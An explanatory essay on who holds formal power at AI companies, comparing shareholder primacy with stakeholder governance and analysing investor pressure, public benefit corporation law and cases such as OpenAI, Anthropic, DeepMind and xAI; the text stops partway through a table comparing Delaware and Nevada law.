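# Giving employees, communities and the public formal power at AI companies alongside shareholders

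## What shareholders control and what formal standing for others means

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can appoint and remove those people. In most American companies, investors and the directors they elect hold these powers. Some AI developers have also given a formal role to people who have not invested. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the trustees of a trust with a stated public purpose elect a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace both structures, and that of Elon Musk's xAI, to concerns about AI safety.

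An AI developer may make a safety promise, such as not to release a model until it passes certain tests or to pause training until the company's security improves. Keeping such a promise can reduce revenue or cause delays, and investors bear much of the loss. Whether the company keeps the promise may then depend on whether anyone other than the investors has the power to enforce it.

### How an American company is governed

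Delaware is a leading place for American companies to incorporate, and its statute is the usual reference point. Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. Every other state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the business. The holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. The directors hire and fire the chief executive. Some major transactions, such as mergers, need the shareholders' approval as well as the board's, but the board and the executives it appoints decide when an AI company releases a model.

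The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. It sets the classes of shares, the votes each class carries and the company's purpose. Delaware gives companies considerable freedom in writing their charters. Directors need not own any stock. The charter can let one class of stock elect some of the directors, and can give those directors more or less than one vote each on the board. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. The charter can even move a power from the board to somebody else, but Blair and Stout (1999) report in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* that charters taking management away from the board seemed not to exist among public companies.

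Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty and care. In Delaware, they owe these to the corporation and its stockholders. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from the State of Delaware, describes both duties. Loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company, keep their own interests out of its decisions, and consider which lawful and ethical course will produce the best outcome for stockholders. Care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts intervene only when directors fall drastically short. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors have no conflict of interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith.

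An ordinary board has more room for caution than people often suppose. Directors who delay a model for three months because an accident could ruin the company face little risk from a lawsuit. The greater risk is that investors who dislike the delay could replace them at the next election.

Investors usually have tighter control over startups. Fan and Nguyen describe how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, ask for board seats and preferred shares, a class of stock that often carries a veto over important corporate actions. In one case they cite, one firm ended up with 60% of a startup and its founder with 3%. Special seats and vetoes are therefore familiar in American companies, but some AI developers are unusual in giving them to people other than investors.

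### Whom directors should serve

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known statement of this view in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that an executive is an employee of the owners and must run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him and his career has not made him an expert on the problem.

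Friedman's tax argument is largely about consent. He allows that owners may have an aim other than profit, as when people set up a hospital or a school, and that the manager then serves that aim. An investor who buys into an AI company whose charter already lets a trust delay its products has accepted such delays in advance, so the tax argument has little force in that case. It has more force against managers who adopt a public mission after investors have put their money in.

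In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Hansmann and Kraakman accept that companies should serve society as a whole and that shareholders' interests deserve no more weight than anyone else's. But they argue that companies serve society best when managers answer to shareholders alone. They reason that shareholders need control because they receive what is left after the company has paid everybody else, and contracts cannot adequately protect that claim. Workers, customers and the public can rely instead on contracts and on regulation such as labour law, product safety rules, environmental law and mass tort law. Even where those protections are imperfect, Hansmann and Kraakman think that giving other groups a share in governance would create more problems than it solved.

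For AI companies, the argument depends heavily on regulation. Where the law already forbids a dangerous release, directors who serve shareholders have to obey it. A voluntary safety commitment matters most where no law yet requires what the company has promised, and in those cases the public may have no contract or regulator to rely on. Hansmann and Kraakman would presumably answer that legislators should write the missing law and leave the board as it is. That answer is reasonable if legislators pass the law in time.

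The main rival view is stakeholder governance. Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management*, defined stakeholders broadly, as all the people and groups that a corporation affects in pursuing its purpose, or that can help or hinder it. This includes employees, customers, suppliers, environmentalists and governments. It also includes stockholders, so Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, complain that contrasting shareholders with stakeholders is like contrasting apples with fruit. For questions of control, it is more useful to define a stakeholder more narrowly, as anyone other than an investor whom the company's conduct materially affects.

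Freeman and his co-authors hold that managers must take the legitimate interests of all these groups into account, and that shareholders profit when managers do so. This advice to managers does not commit anyone to sharing power. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, preferred voluntary changes in directors' behavior over structural reform or legislation, and doubted that bringing stakeholder groups into decisions was always wise.

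Blair and Stout use economics to reach a similar conclusion. Employees, executives, creditors and sometimes a local community put effort and money into a company and cannot easily take them elsewhere, and no contract can settle in advance how to divide what they produce together. So all of them, shareholders included, give up control to the corporation, and its board mediates between them. Blair and Stout conclude that neither shareholders nor other stakeholders should directly control the board. They therefore disagree with legal scholars who want employees to have board seats or a right to sue.

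"Stakeholder governance" can therefore mean two different things. In what Hansmann and Kraakman call the fiduciary model, only investors have representatives on the board, but the directors have discretion to look after everyone else. In what they call the representative model, other groups appoint directors too. Hansmann and Kraakman reject both. Their objection to the fiduciary model, which is the harder one to answer, is that managers with wide discretion tend to favour themselves and courts cannot enforce a duty as fine-grained as fairness to everybody. Their forecast that the world would settle on shareholder primacy has held up less well. *The end of the 'End of History for Corporate Law'?* (Welsh, Spender and colleagues, 2014) points to the continued importance of the stakeholder model.

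### Six grades of formal standing

Formal standing is power held under a law, a charter or a contract. Freeman and Reed distinguish formal or voting power from economic power, exerted through the market, and political power, exerted through the political process. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. The employees cast no vote, but they had economic power for as long as they could work elsewhere.

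Formal standing comes in six grades, illustrated here with a hypothetical AI developer called Marlow. Marlow has promised not to release any model until outside testers have checked whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The tests will take two more months, but a rival has just launched a better product, and Marlow's largest investors want it to release the model now.

The weakest form of formal standing gives a group the right to have directors consider its interests alongside those of shareholders, as the directors of a public benefit corporation must. If Marlow's directors spend an hour discussing the danger to the public, record the discussion in the minutes and approve the release, they have arguably met this duty.

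A right to be informed gives people information but no power over the decision. Marlow's charter requires the company to send its safety reports to an elected staff committee thirty days before any release. If the committee learns that the tests are unfinished, it can protest and perhaps alert a regulator, but it cannot stop the launch.

Electing directors gives a group representation on the board, but not necessarily control of its decisions. Marlow's employees elect two of its seven directors, who vote to wait and lose five to two. If employees had elected four directors, they could have won the vote. But those four might not all have voted to wait, because directors elected by employees owe the same fiduciary duties as the rest of the board and may disagree with the people who elected them.

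A vote on specified matters lets a group vote on them directly rather than through the board. Under Marlow's charter, any change to the testing policy needs more than half the votes in a joint ballot, where staff cast 30% of the votes and shareholders cast 70%. Staff who vote together can block a change only if shareholders with another 20% of the total vote join them.

The holder of a veto can block a decision without anyone else's support. Suppose an AI company, Marlow, cannot release a model early unless the trustees of an independent trust agree. If the trustees refuse, the release has to wait. But the trustees can only block decisions, so they cannot order Marlow to hire more testers or spend more on security.

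The strongest grade is a right to sue for enforcement. Marlow has signed an agreement with the state's attorney general that binds it to finish the tests. When the board approves the release before they are finished, the attorney general asks a judge to stop it. This power ranks highest because the others may depend on it. If Marlow ignored the trustees' veto, the trustees would need a court too.

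The ranking is rough. A lawsuit can enforce only the underlying duty, so a right to sue over the duty to weigh interests would achieve little against a board whose minutes show that it weighed them. The right to choose four of seven directors gives more power than a veto over a trivial matter. Companies can also combine grades. For example, a trust that elects directors will be more effective if it also has a right to the information it needs to judge them.

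### Arrangements that give no such power, and founder control

Several common practices resemble formal standing but don't confer it. Directors can ignore the advice of an outside expert panel or the opinions they hear in a public consultation. Such advice can still be useful, and Freeman and Reed mention public utilities that successfully used stakeholder advisory groups when setting their rates, but the company decides whether to ask again. Signing a public statement of values also gives employees and customers no vote. One example is the new statement on the purpose of a corporation that more than 200 chief executives affiliated with the Business Roundtable, an American business association, adopted in 2019, as recounted by UVA Darden, Freeman's business school.

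Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board safety committee. Under the Delaware Code, such a committee consists of directors, so if investors elect the whole board, they will have elected every member of the committee.

Philanthropy gives outsiders money without giving them control. Employee stock ownership gives workers votes, but only as investors. An engineer at Marlow with most of her savings in its shares has the same financial reason as a venture capital firm to want an early release. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholder primacy has succeeded partly because workers who own shares increasingly have the same economic interests as other shareholders. Employees do have formal standing if the charter creates a class of stock that only current employees may hold and that elects directors but pays little or nothing, because those votes come with the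 job.

Founder control is even easier to confuse with stakeholder power, because it too can shield a company from its investors. Founders get it through shares that carry extra votes. Suppose Marlow's founder owns 15 of every 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one. She has 150 votes against 85, or about 64% of the total. At ten votes a share, she would have a majority with anything above one-eleventh of the stock. She can use those votes to finish the tests whatever the other shareholders think. But the safety commitment depends on her continued support, because she can also use her votes to drop the tests, and no employee, trustee or member of the public can object with any legal effect.

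Friedman did not object to an individual proprietor giving up profit for a social purpose, because the money is his own. This defence only partly covers Marlow's founder. If all the shares have an equal claim on profits, $85 of every $100 that her caution costs the shareholders is other people's money.

All these arrangements can look effective while the safe choice is also the profitable one. A trust's approval of a release that investors also want doesn't show that the trust could have stopped it. The useful test of any power is therefore whether it still works when using it costs investors money. A power passes only if its holders can act without the investors' consent, investors have no quick way to remove the holders or take the power back, and the company can bear the loss without giving in to whoever finances it. Marlow's trustees meet the first condition, but they would fail the second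 if shareholders could strike the veto from the charter by a simple majority. The veto would then delay the release only until the shareholders voted.

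## How investor pressure reaches a safety commitment

Marlow's investors may want an early release even if they are careful and well informed, because they receive the revenue while other people would bear most of the damage if something went wrong.

### Why a harmful release can be a good investment

Suppose the release would earn Marlow $2 billion now and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of harm. Marlow would bear $10 billion of that harm, through damages, fines and lost business, and people outside the company would bear the rest. A 1% chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, so shareholders expect to gain $1.9 billion. Society's expected loss from the accident is $5 billion, or $3 billion after subtracting the $2 billion of revenue.

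On these figures, shareholders profit from a release whenever the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society benefits only if it is below 0.4%.

Suppose that two more months of testing would cost Marlow $300 million in sales and cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Society's expected loss would fall by $4.5 billion, far more than the testing would cost. Marlow's own expected loss would fall by only $90 million, so the delay would leave its shareholders $210 million worse off.

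The example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain were $4 billion, society would benefit from the release even at a 1% risk. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might also prefer to wait, because an accident on this scale would damage her other holdings. But limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, however large the harm, so some gap between their interests and society's will usually remain.

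Anthropic said in the draft prospectus for its share sale that returns on its safety spending were unclear and that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). In one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

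### Conditions attached to funding

Investors have most leverage when a company needs their money, and they can make payment depend on a change they want. OpenAI's investors did this in 2024 and 2025, when its nonprofit controlled the business and capped their returns at 100 times their original stake, with any profit above that going to the nonprofit. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit structure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, and announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

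Under the SoftBank terms, missing the deadline could cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. The nonprofit's directors knew this, so nobody had to order them to approve the change. OpenAI had already argued publicly in late 2024 that it "must" restructure to raise the capital it needed, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts.

OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025 and removed the profit caps. An earlier plan would also have taken control away from the nonprofit, but the nonprofit kept it after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The funding conditions concerned the company's structure and did not mention any particular safety test, but they mattered for safety because the structure determined who could insist on a test.

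Funding conditions can also have little to do with how cautious a company is. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes Amazon's terms for Anthropic. Amazon invested $8 billion in notes that convert into non-voting stock, and it has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It also offers Anthropic a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets its own milestones for delivering computing capacity.

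### Board seats and consent rights

A veto over issuing new shares can give an investor influence over a product launch. If Marlow must sell stock to pay for two extra months of testing, an investor with that veto can block the sale until Marlow agrees to release the model.

Investors have limited power to apply this pressure at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public prospectus, Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot outvote the founders on those matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) overstates this when it complains that they have "zero voice".

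Investors can also put pressure on a company without holding a board seat. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but it joined the campaign that reversed Sam Altman's dismissal.

### Computing power bought from investors

Training and running AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips. A few large companies supply most of this computing capacity, and several of them also own shares in the developers. In its September 2026 draft prospectus, Anthropic said it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that about 80% of that sum either cannot be cancelled or must be paid even if Anthropic does not use the capacity.

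| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1bn, April 2026 to July 2033 | No; it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 | No; similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4bn, November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not remedy it |
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn in equipment leases | Largely not, except after a default |
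| xAI | Up to $84.5bn, through 2029 | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |

By the public filing of 26 October, the xAI agreements had risen to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Published totals differ because they count different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate includes spending that may never happen, and that Anthropic redacted its own total. By the listing in November, the reported figure was nearly $900 billion.

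Fixed bills make caution more expensive, because a company that delays a model loses revenue but still owes its suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. To pay those bills, it must grow very quickly or raise more money, and either makes it depend on investors' goodwill.

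Anthropic has ample cash for now. It held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then raised over $107 billion around its listing, including a $26 billion private placement whose buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Even with no revenue, these sums would cover those five deals for a little over two years. A training delay can also free up chips to serve customers, who Anthropic says want more computing power than it can supply. The spending commitments therefore put much less pressure on Anthropic to avoid a six-week delay in 2026 than they would to avoid a long delay after it had spent much of this money.

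A supplier could also apply pressure directly. Anthropic warned in the draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers, distributors and competitors, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It added that its business could suffer if suppliers cut off its computing power or raised the price. The warning is not evidence that any supplier has used such a threat to loosen a safety limit.

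### Lawsuits

The business judgment rule already shields a careful board from most shareholder lawsuits over a delay. The board of a public benefit corporation has further protection. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this corporate form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate". He said shareholders would find it harder to sue such a board for putting safety ahead of profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that put profit ahead of safety.

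Once a company sells shares to the public, investors can also sue if it misled them. This gives the company a reason to warn them in advance that caution could slow it down. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investors who bought shares after reading this would struggle to claim that the company had misled them about the risk of later delays.

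A company that advertises a safety promise and quietly breaks it could face the same kind of claim. But the claim would compensate shareholders for a fall in the stock, and the people harmed by the model would need a separate case. The prospectus is also written for investors, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else.

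### The share price after a listing

When a company's share price falls, its next sale of shares raises less and the stock its staff hold loses value, although the fall takes no cash out of the company. Before Anthropic listed, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to balance profit against a public benefit might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, so a missed release might make them sell.

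In the first prominent case, however, the share price rose after a safety delay. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

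The evidence that investors reward restraint is weak. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Investors could also have read in the October prospectus about a delay. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models three weeks earlier, so it had fresh products to sell.

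Anthropic's restraint also included pausing the general release of some new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But public shareholders have not yet seen a delay that visibly cuts the company's sales, and they could react very differently to one.

### Equity held by staff and executives

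Shares give the people who make safety decisions a personal financial stake in the outcome. Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of their stake by about $1.8 billion. The rise on 30 November made them roughly $26 billion richer on paper, so caution was in their financial interest that day. If a future delay lowers the price, standing by it will cost them sums on the same scale.

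The listing also made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, which gives them a similar reason to dislike a costly delay. OpenAI's employees held valuable equity when they campaigned for Altman's return in 2023. They may have had other reasons, such as loyalty to him or doubts about the board's judgment, and we can't tell from their shareholdings which reason mattered most.

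### Promises that become expensive to keep

A company often benefits from a safety promise before the promise becomes a burden. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Cautious customers and investors may respond the same way.

Suppose Marlow's promise to finish outside testing is worth $500 million in easier hiring and fundraising. Keeping the promise later costs shareholders the $210 million calculated above, so they still come out $290 million ahead. But once Marlow has hired the staff and raised the money, it can gain another $210 million by breaking the promise. If recruits expect this, they will not believe the promise, and Marlow will lose the $500 million. Its shareholders are therefore better off if Marlow cannot go back on the promise.

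Reputation gives a safety commitment some protection, since a company that breaks one promise will find it harder to get people to believe the next. This protection is weaker when a single release is worth a fortune or a rival is about to take the lead. A published safety policy also offers little protection, because the company that wrote it can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic has done.

The economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers described a similar problem in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988). Workers and suppliers rely on understandings that aren't written in any contract, such as an expectation that years of loyal work will lead to better pay. Shareholders benefit from hiring managers who honour these understandings, because people then put more effort into the company. But somebody who buys the company against the managers' wishes can replace them, break the understandings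 and keep the savings. Part of the price paid to the old shareholders may then come from money that would have gone to the workers. If workers expect this, they will stop making the extra effort.

Blair and Stout's independent board offers a remedy by reassuring everyone else that their contribution is safe. The same reasoning supports denying investors power over an AI company's safety promise, but it does not settle who should hold that power instead.

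The main objection is that the people given formal power may want the same thing as the investors. Suppose Marlow gives a veto to its 5,000 employees, who together own 10% of its shares. Skipping the tests would be worth $21 million to them as shareholders. If the harm to outsiders fell evenly on the world's eight billion people, the employees' combined share of the extra expected harm would be less than $3,000. Unless they care about other people or their professional reputations, they will vote with the investors.

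A nonprofit can have the same conflict. The OpenAI Foundation received a stake in the business worth about $130 billion at the conversion, so a costly delay could shrink the money it has to give away. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, which removes the most obvious conflict. But TIME reports that Anthropic's executives chose the first five trustees, and people chosen by management may share its view of which risks are worth taking.

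### DeepMind's attempt to regain independence

If non-investors are to hold power, the timing matters. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal, but they sold the company without a legal structure that would let it refuse Google's instructions.

After selling DeepMind to Google, the lab's founders spent years seeking an independent legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021. They reasoned that a single company should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. That spring, DeepMind's managers told staff that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, Google merged the lab with its Brain research team.

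After Google bought DeepMind, the founders had little to bargain with. Before the sale, they could have made independence a condition and walked away if Google refused. Once Google owned the lab, it would have been giving up control and getting nothing in return. DeepMind also needed Google's money. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders could still threaten to resign, but that was economic power, and Google could weigh the threat against the value of keeping control.

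OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position in 2025, even though its business also needed investors' money. The nonprofit still controlled the business, and two attorneys general had legal authority over the terms on which it could give up that control.

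## A legal duty to weigh other interests: the public benefit corporation

DeepMind's founders tried to secure a public purpose after they had sold their company. Founders can do so much earlier by incorporating as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh other people's interests alongside those of shareholders. Delaware has offered this form since 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations*, a law-school text from H2O. Anthropic uses it, as does OpenAI's business.

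### What Delaware's statute requires

Delaware's rules are in a short subchapter of its corporate law, *Public Benefit Corporations*. The company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit that it will promote. Almost any positive effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, including artistic, religious and technological effects, as does reducing harm to them.

Companies can therefore choose very broad wording. Willison (2026) found in Anthropic's early documents that in 2021 the company committed to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) keeps that purpose. Both wordings treat developing AI as part of the benefit, so a director who wants to release a model can cite the purpose almost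 as easily as one who wants to wait.

Section 365 then requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It doesn't rank these interests or set a minimum weight for any of them, so a board could give safety great weight one year and much less the next without changing the charter. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule and may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Delaware's attorney general described this as "primacy for safety and security" in a statement published by Delaware News (2025).

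The same section protects directors who strike the balance badly. The law treats them as having met their fiduciary duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict unless it would be one at an ordinary corporation. Directors without a conflict are also generally safe from damages. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, and under section 365 these directors' failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter says otherwise.

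At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring progress, reports the facts and assesses the result. A charter or bylaw can require the company to publish the statement or use an outside standard, but Delaware law requires neither. If its board chose the number of safety papers published as the measure, an AI company could report that number and leave out how many tests it cut short.

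Even a duty to publish reports may have little effect without enforcement. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray checked companies in states that require public reports and found that fewer than one in ten had complied.

### Who can enforce the duty

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook points out that an ordinary corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf.

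Many more shareholders can meet the threshold once a company is listed. Before Anthropic's offering, a Reuters report carried by The Standard as *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that value, 2% of the company would cost $30 billion, so if Anthropic had stayed private, only a few large investors or founders could have sued alone. Meeting the $2 million threshold for listed companies would take about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83, which many pension funds and some employees could easily own.

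People outside the company have no such right, however badly its conduct affects them. Under Section 365, the public-benefit provisions give directors no duty to any person based on that person's interest in the benefit or in the company's conduct. The board must balance the interests of a town next to a data centre, or of a patient whose hospital relies on the model, but neither the town nor the patient can ask a court to check that it did so.

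People affected by a public benefit corporation who own no shares in it keep whatever rights they have under other laws. Someone injured by a defective model may be able to sue the company for the injury, but she cannot sue on the ground that its directors gave too little weight to people like her when they approved the release.

A campaigning charity could try to get around this by buying $2 million of stock and suing as a stockholder. In a derivative suit, it would generally need to have owned shares when the board made the decision. Its chance of winning would still depend on the lenient standard in section 365.

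### A delay and a release under the same duty

Suppose Marlow is a listed public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the safe development of AI. Its directors have read a report showing that two more months of testing would cut the risk of a catastrophic accident from 1% to 0.1% but reduce sales by $300 million.

The board votes to wait. A hedge fund with $50 million of Marlow's stock sues, arguing that the directors sacrificed its returns. The fund owns enough stock to sue but will almost certainly lose. The directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and a sensible person could decide to give up $300 million for a tenfold reduction in the risk.

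Suppose that a different board, given the same report, approves the release. Its minutes record that a rival already sells a similar model, that experts disagree about the 1% figure, and that Marlow needs revenue to pay for safety research. A stockholder with $3 million of shares sues because she thinks the directors neglected the public. She cannot rely on the directors' ownership of Marlow stock. She has to persuade the judge that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the release.

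Her case is stronger than the hedge fund's, because many people would call a 1% risk of catastrophe reckless. But the directors have reasons a judge could accept, and judges are wary of replacing a board's estimate of a technical risk with their own. The statute probably protects this board too. She would have a much better chance if the directors had approved the release without opening the report, or if one of them had been secretly negotiating a job with the customer who wanted the model.

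Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided whether any board of a public benefit corporation properly balanced the interests it must weigh. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the duty as untested at companies that may be worth trillions of dollars. The listed companies that already use the form, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

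### Where the form changes most: a sale of the company

An ordinary board could also have delayed Marlow's model, since the business judgment rule protects careful decisions. The public benefit form expands directors' freedom more when somebody offers to buy the company. Under a 1986 Delaware ruling about the cosmetics company Revlon, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation for cash must seek the best price reasonably available. They can't accept a lower offer just because they prefer that buyer's values.

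Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him as the owner of a public forum. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have been required to weigh other considerations. Being able to do so could matter greatly to an AI company if a bidder planned to close its safety team.

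Older laws offer some evidence about whether directors would use it. More than thirty American states, though not Delaware, adopted constituency statutes, many of them during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. These laws let directors consider employees, communities and other stakeholders when deciding whether to sell the company.

Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, studied what directors did with this permission. They examined the terms negotiated in more than a hundred sales of public companies to private equity firms over two decades, all governed by constituency statutes. Private equity buyers often borrow heavily and cut costs, so employees had good reason to want protection. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but negotiated very little for anyone else. The few protections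 that employees or communities received were mostly too weak to matter.

*Stakeholder Capitalism in the Time of COVID* (2023), by the same three authors, examines more than a hundred acquisitions of public companies during the pandemic, when executives were talking much more about stakeholders. Each deal was worth at least $1 billion, and together they were worth over $700 billion. Again, shareholders and corporate leaders did well, while directors largely failed to obtain protection for employees who might lose their jobs, or for suppliers, communities and the environment. The paper attributes this pattern to leaders' incentives. A chief executive who owns stock gains from a higher sale price but gains nothing from a clause that limits layoffs after she has left.

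Defenders of stakeholder governance do not think this settles the matter. William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali (2021) defended board discretion in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, a reply to an earlier article by Bebchuk and Tallarita. One argument on their side is that the sale of a company is an unusually hard case. Shareholders must approve it, the price is easy to compare, and the directors will soon leave, so they have little reason to protect relationships with staff. A board that expects to run the company for another ten years depends on its employees' goodwill and may treat them better.

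The samples also include only sales that boards agreed to, so they would miss any board that turned a buyer away because it feared for the workforce. This could make directors look more indifferent than they are, but it does not explain why those who did sell asked for so little.

Another reply is that the old statutes only permitted directors to consider stakeholders, whereas the law on public benefit corporations requires them to. The economist Colin Mayer, who wrote a response to Bebchuk and Tallarita, has long argued that the law should commit companies to a purpose rather than rely on managers' goodwill. On paper, Delaware's statute does this. But outsiders cannot enforce the duty and stockholders can enforce it only in extreme cases, so directors have much the same incentives as under the old statutes. The studies therefore give reason for concern about AI companies, even though none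 of the deals involved a safety commitment. They suggest that a board will protect outsiders at shareholders' expense mainly when its members already want to, or when someone other than shareholders can replace them.

### Joining and leaving the form

Delaware's original 2013 act made it hard for an existing company to become a public benefit corporation. Holders of 90% of the shares in every class had to approve, and objecting shareholders could claim appraisal, a right to have a court set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it in cash. The state lowered the required vote to two-thirds in 2015. Leaving the form also took a two-thirds vote.

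In 2020, Delaware removed these special rules. The 2017 code, reproduced in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), has a section headed "votes required; appraisal rights" that is missing from the 2020 edition. A company now becomes or stops being a public benefit corporation the same way it makes most other charter amendments, with the board proposing the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approving it. The 2020 changes also made directors' protection from damages automatic; previously, a company had to write it into its charter.

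Making it easier to become a public benefit corporation probably helped the form spread. Veeva Systems, a software company that had listed in 2013 as an ordinary corporation, converted in 2021. But the commitment is weaker if it is also easier to drop. If Marlow's board wants to drop the duty, holders of 51% of the voting shares can now approve the change, which once took 67%. A founder with 64% of the votes could approve it alone. A company that wants its purpose to last can require a larger majority in its charter, or give someone other than shareholders a veto over the amendment.

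### How xAI left

Elon Musk's xAI showed that a company can quietly give up benefit corporation status, even in a state with stricter rules. *Filing History* (SilverFlume, 2023), from Nevada's business register, dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation, with a purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder quoted this as the company's aim, but the words come from the state's definition of a general public benefit and are not specific to AI.

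The Nevada Legislature's *Benefit Corporations* chapter is in several ways more demanding than Delaware's law.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
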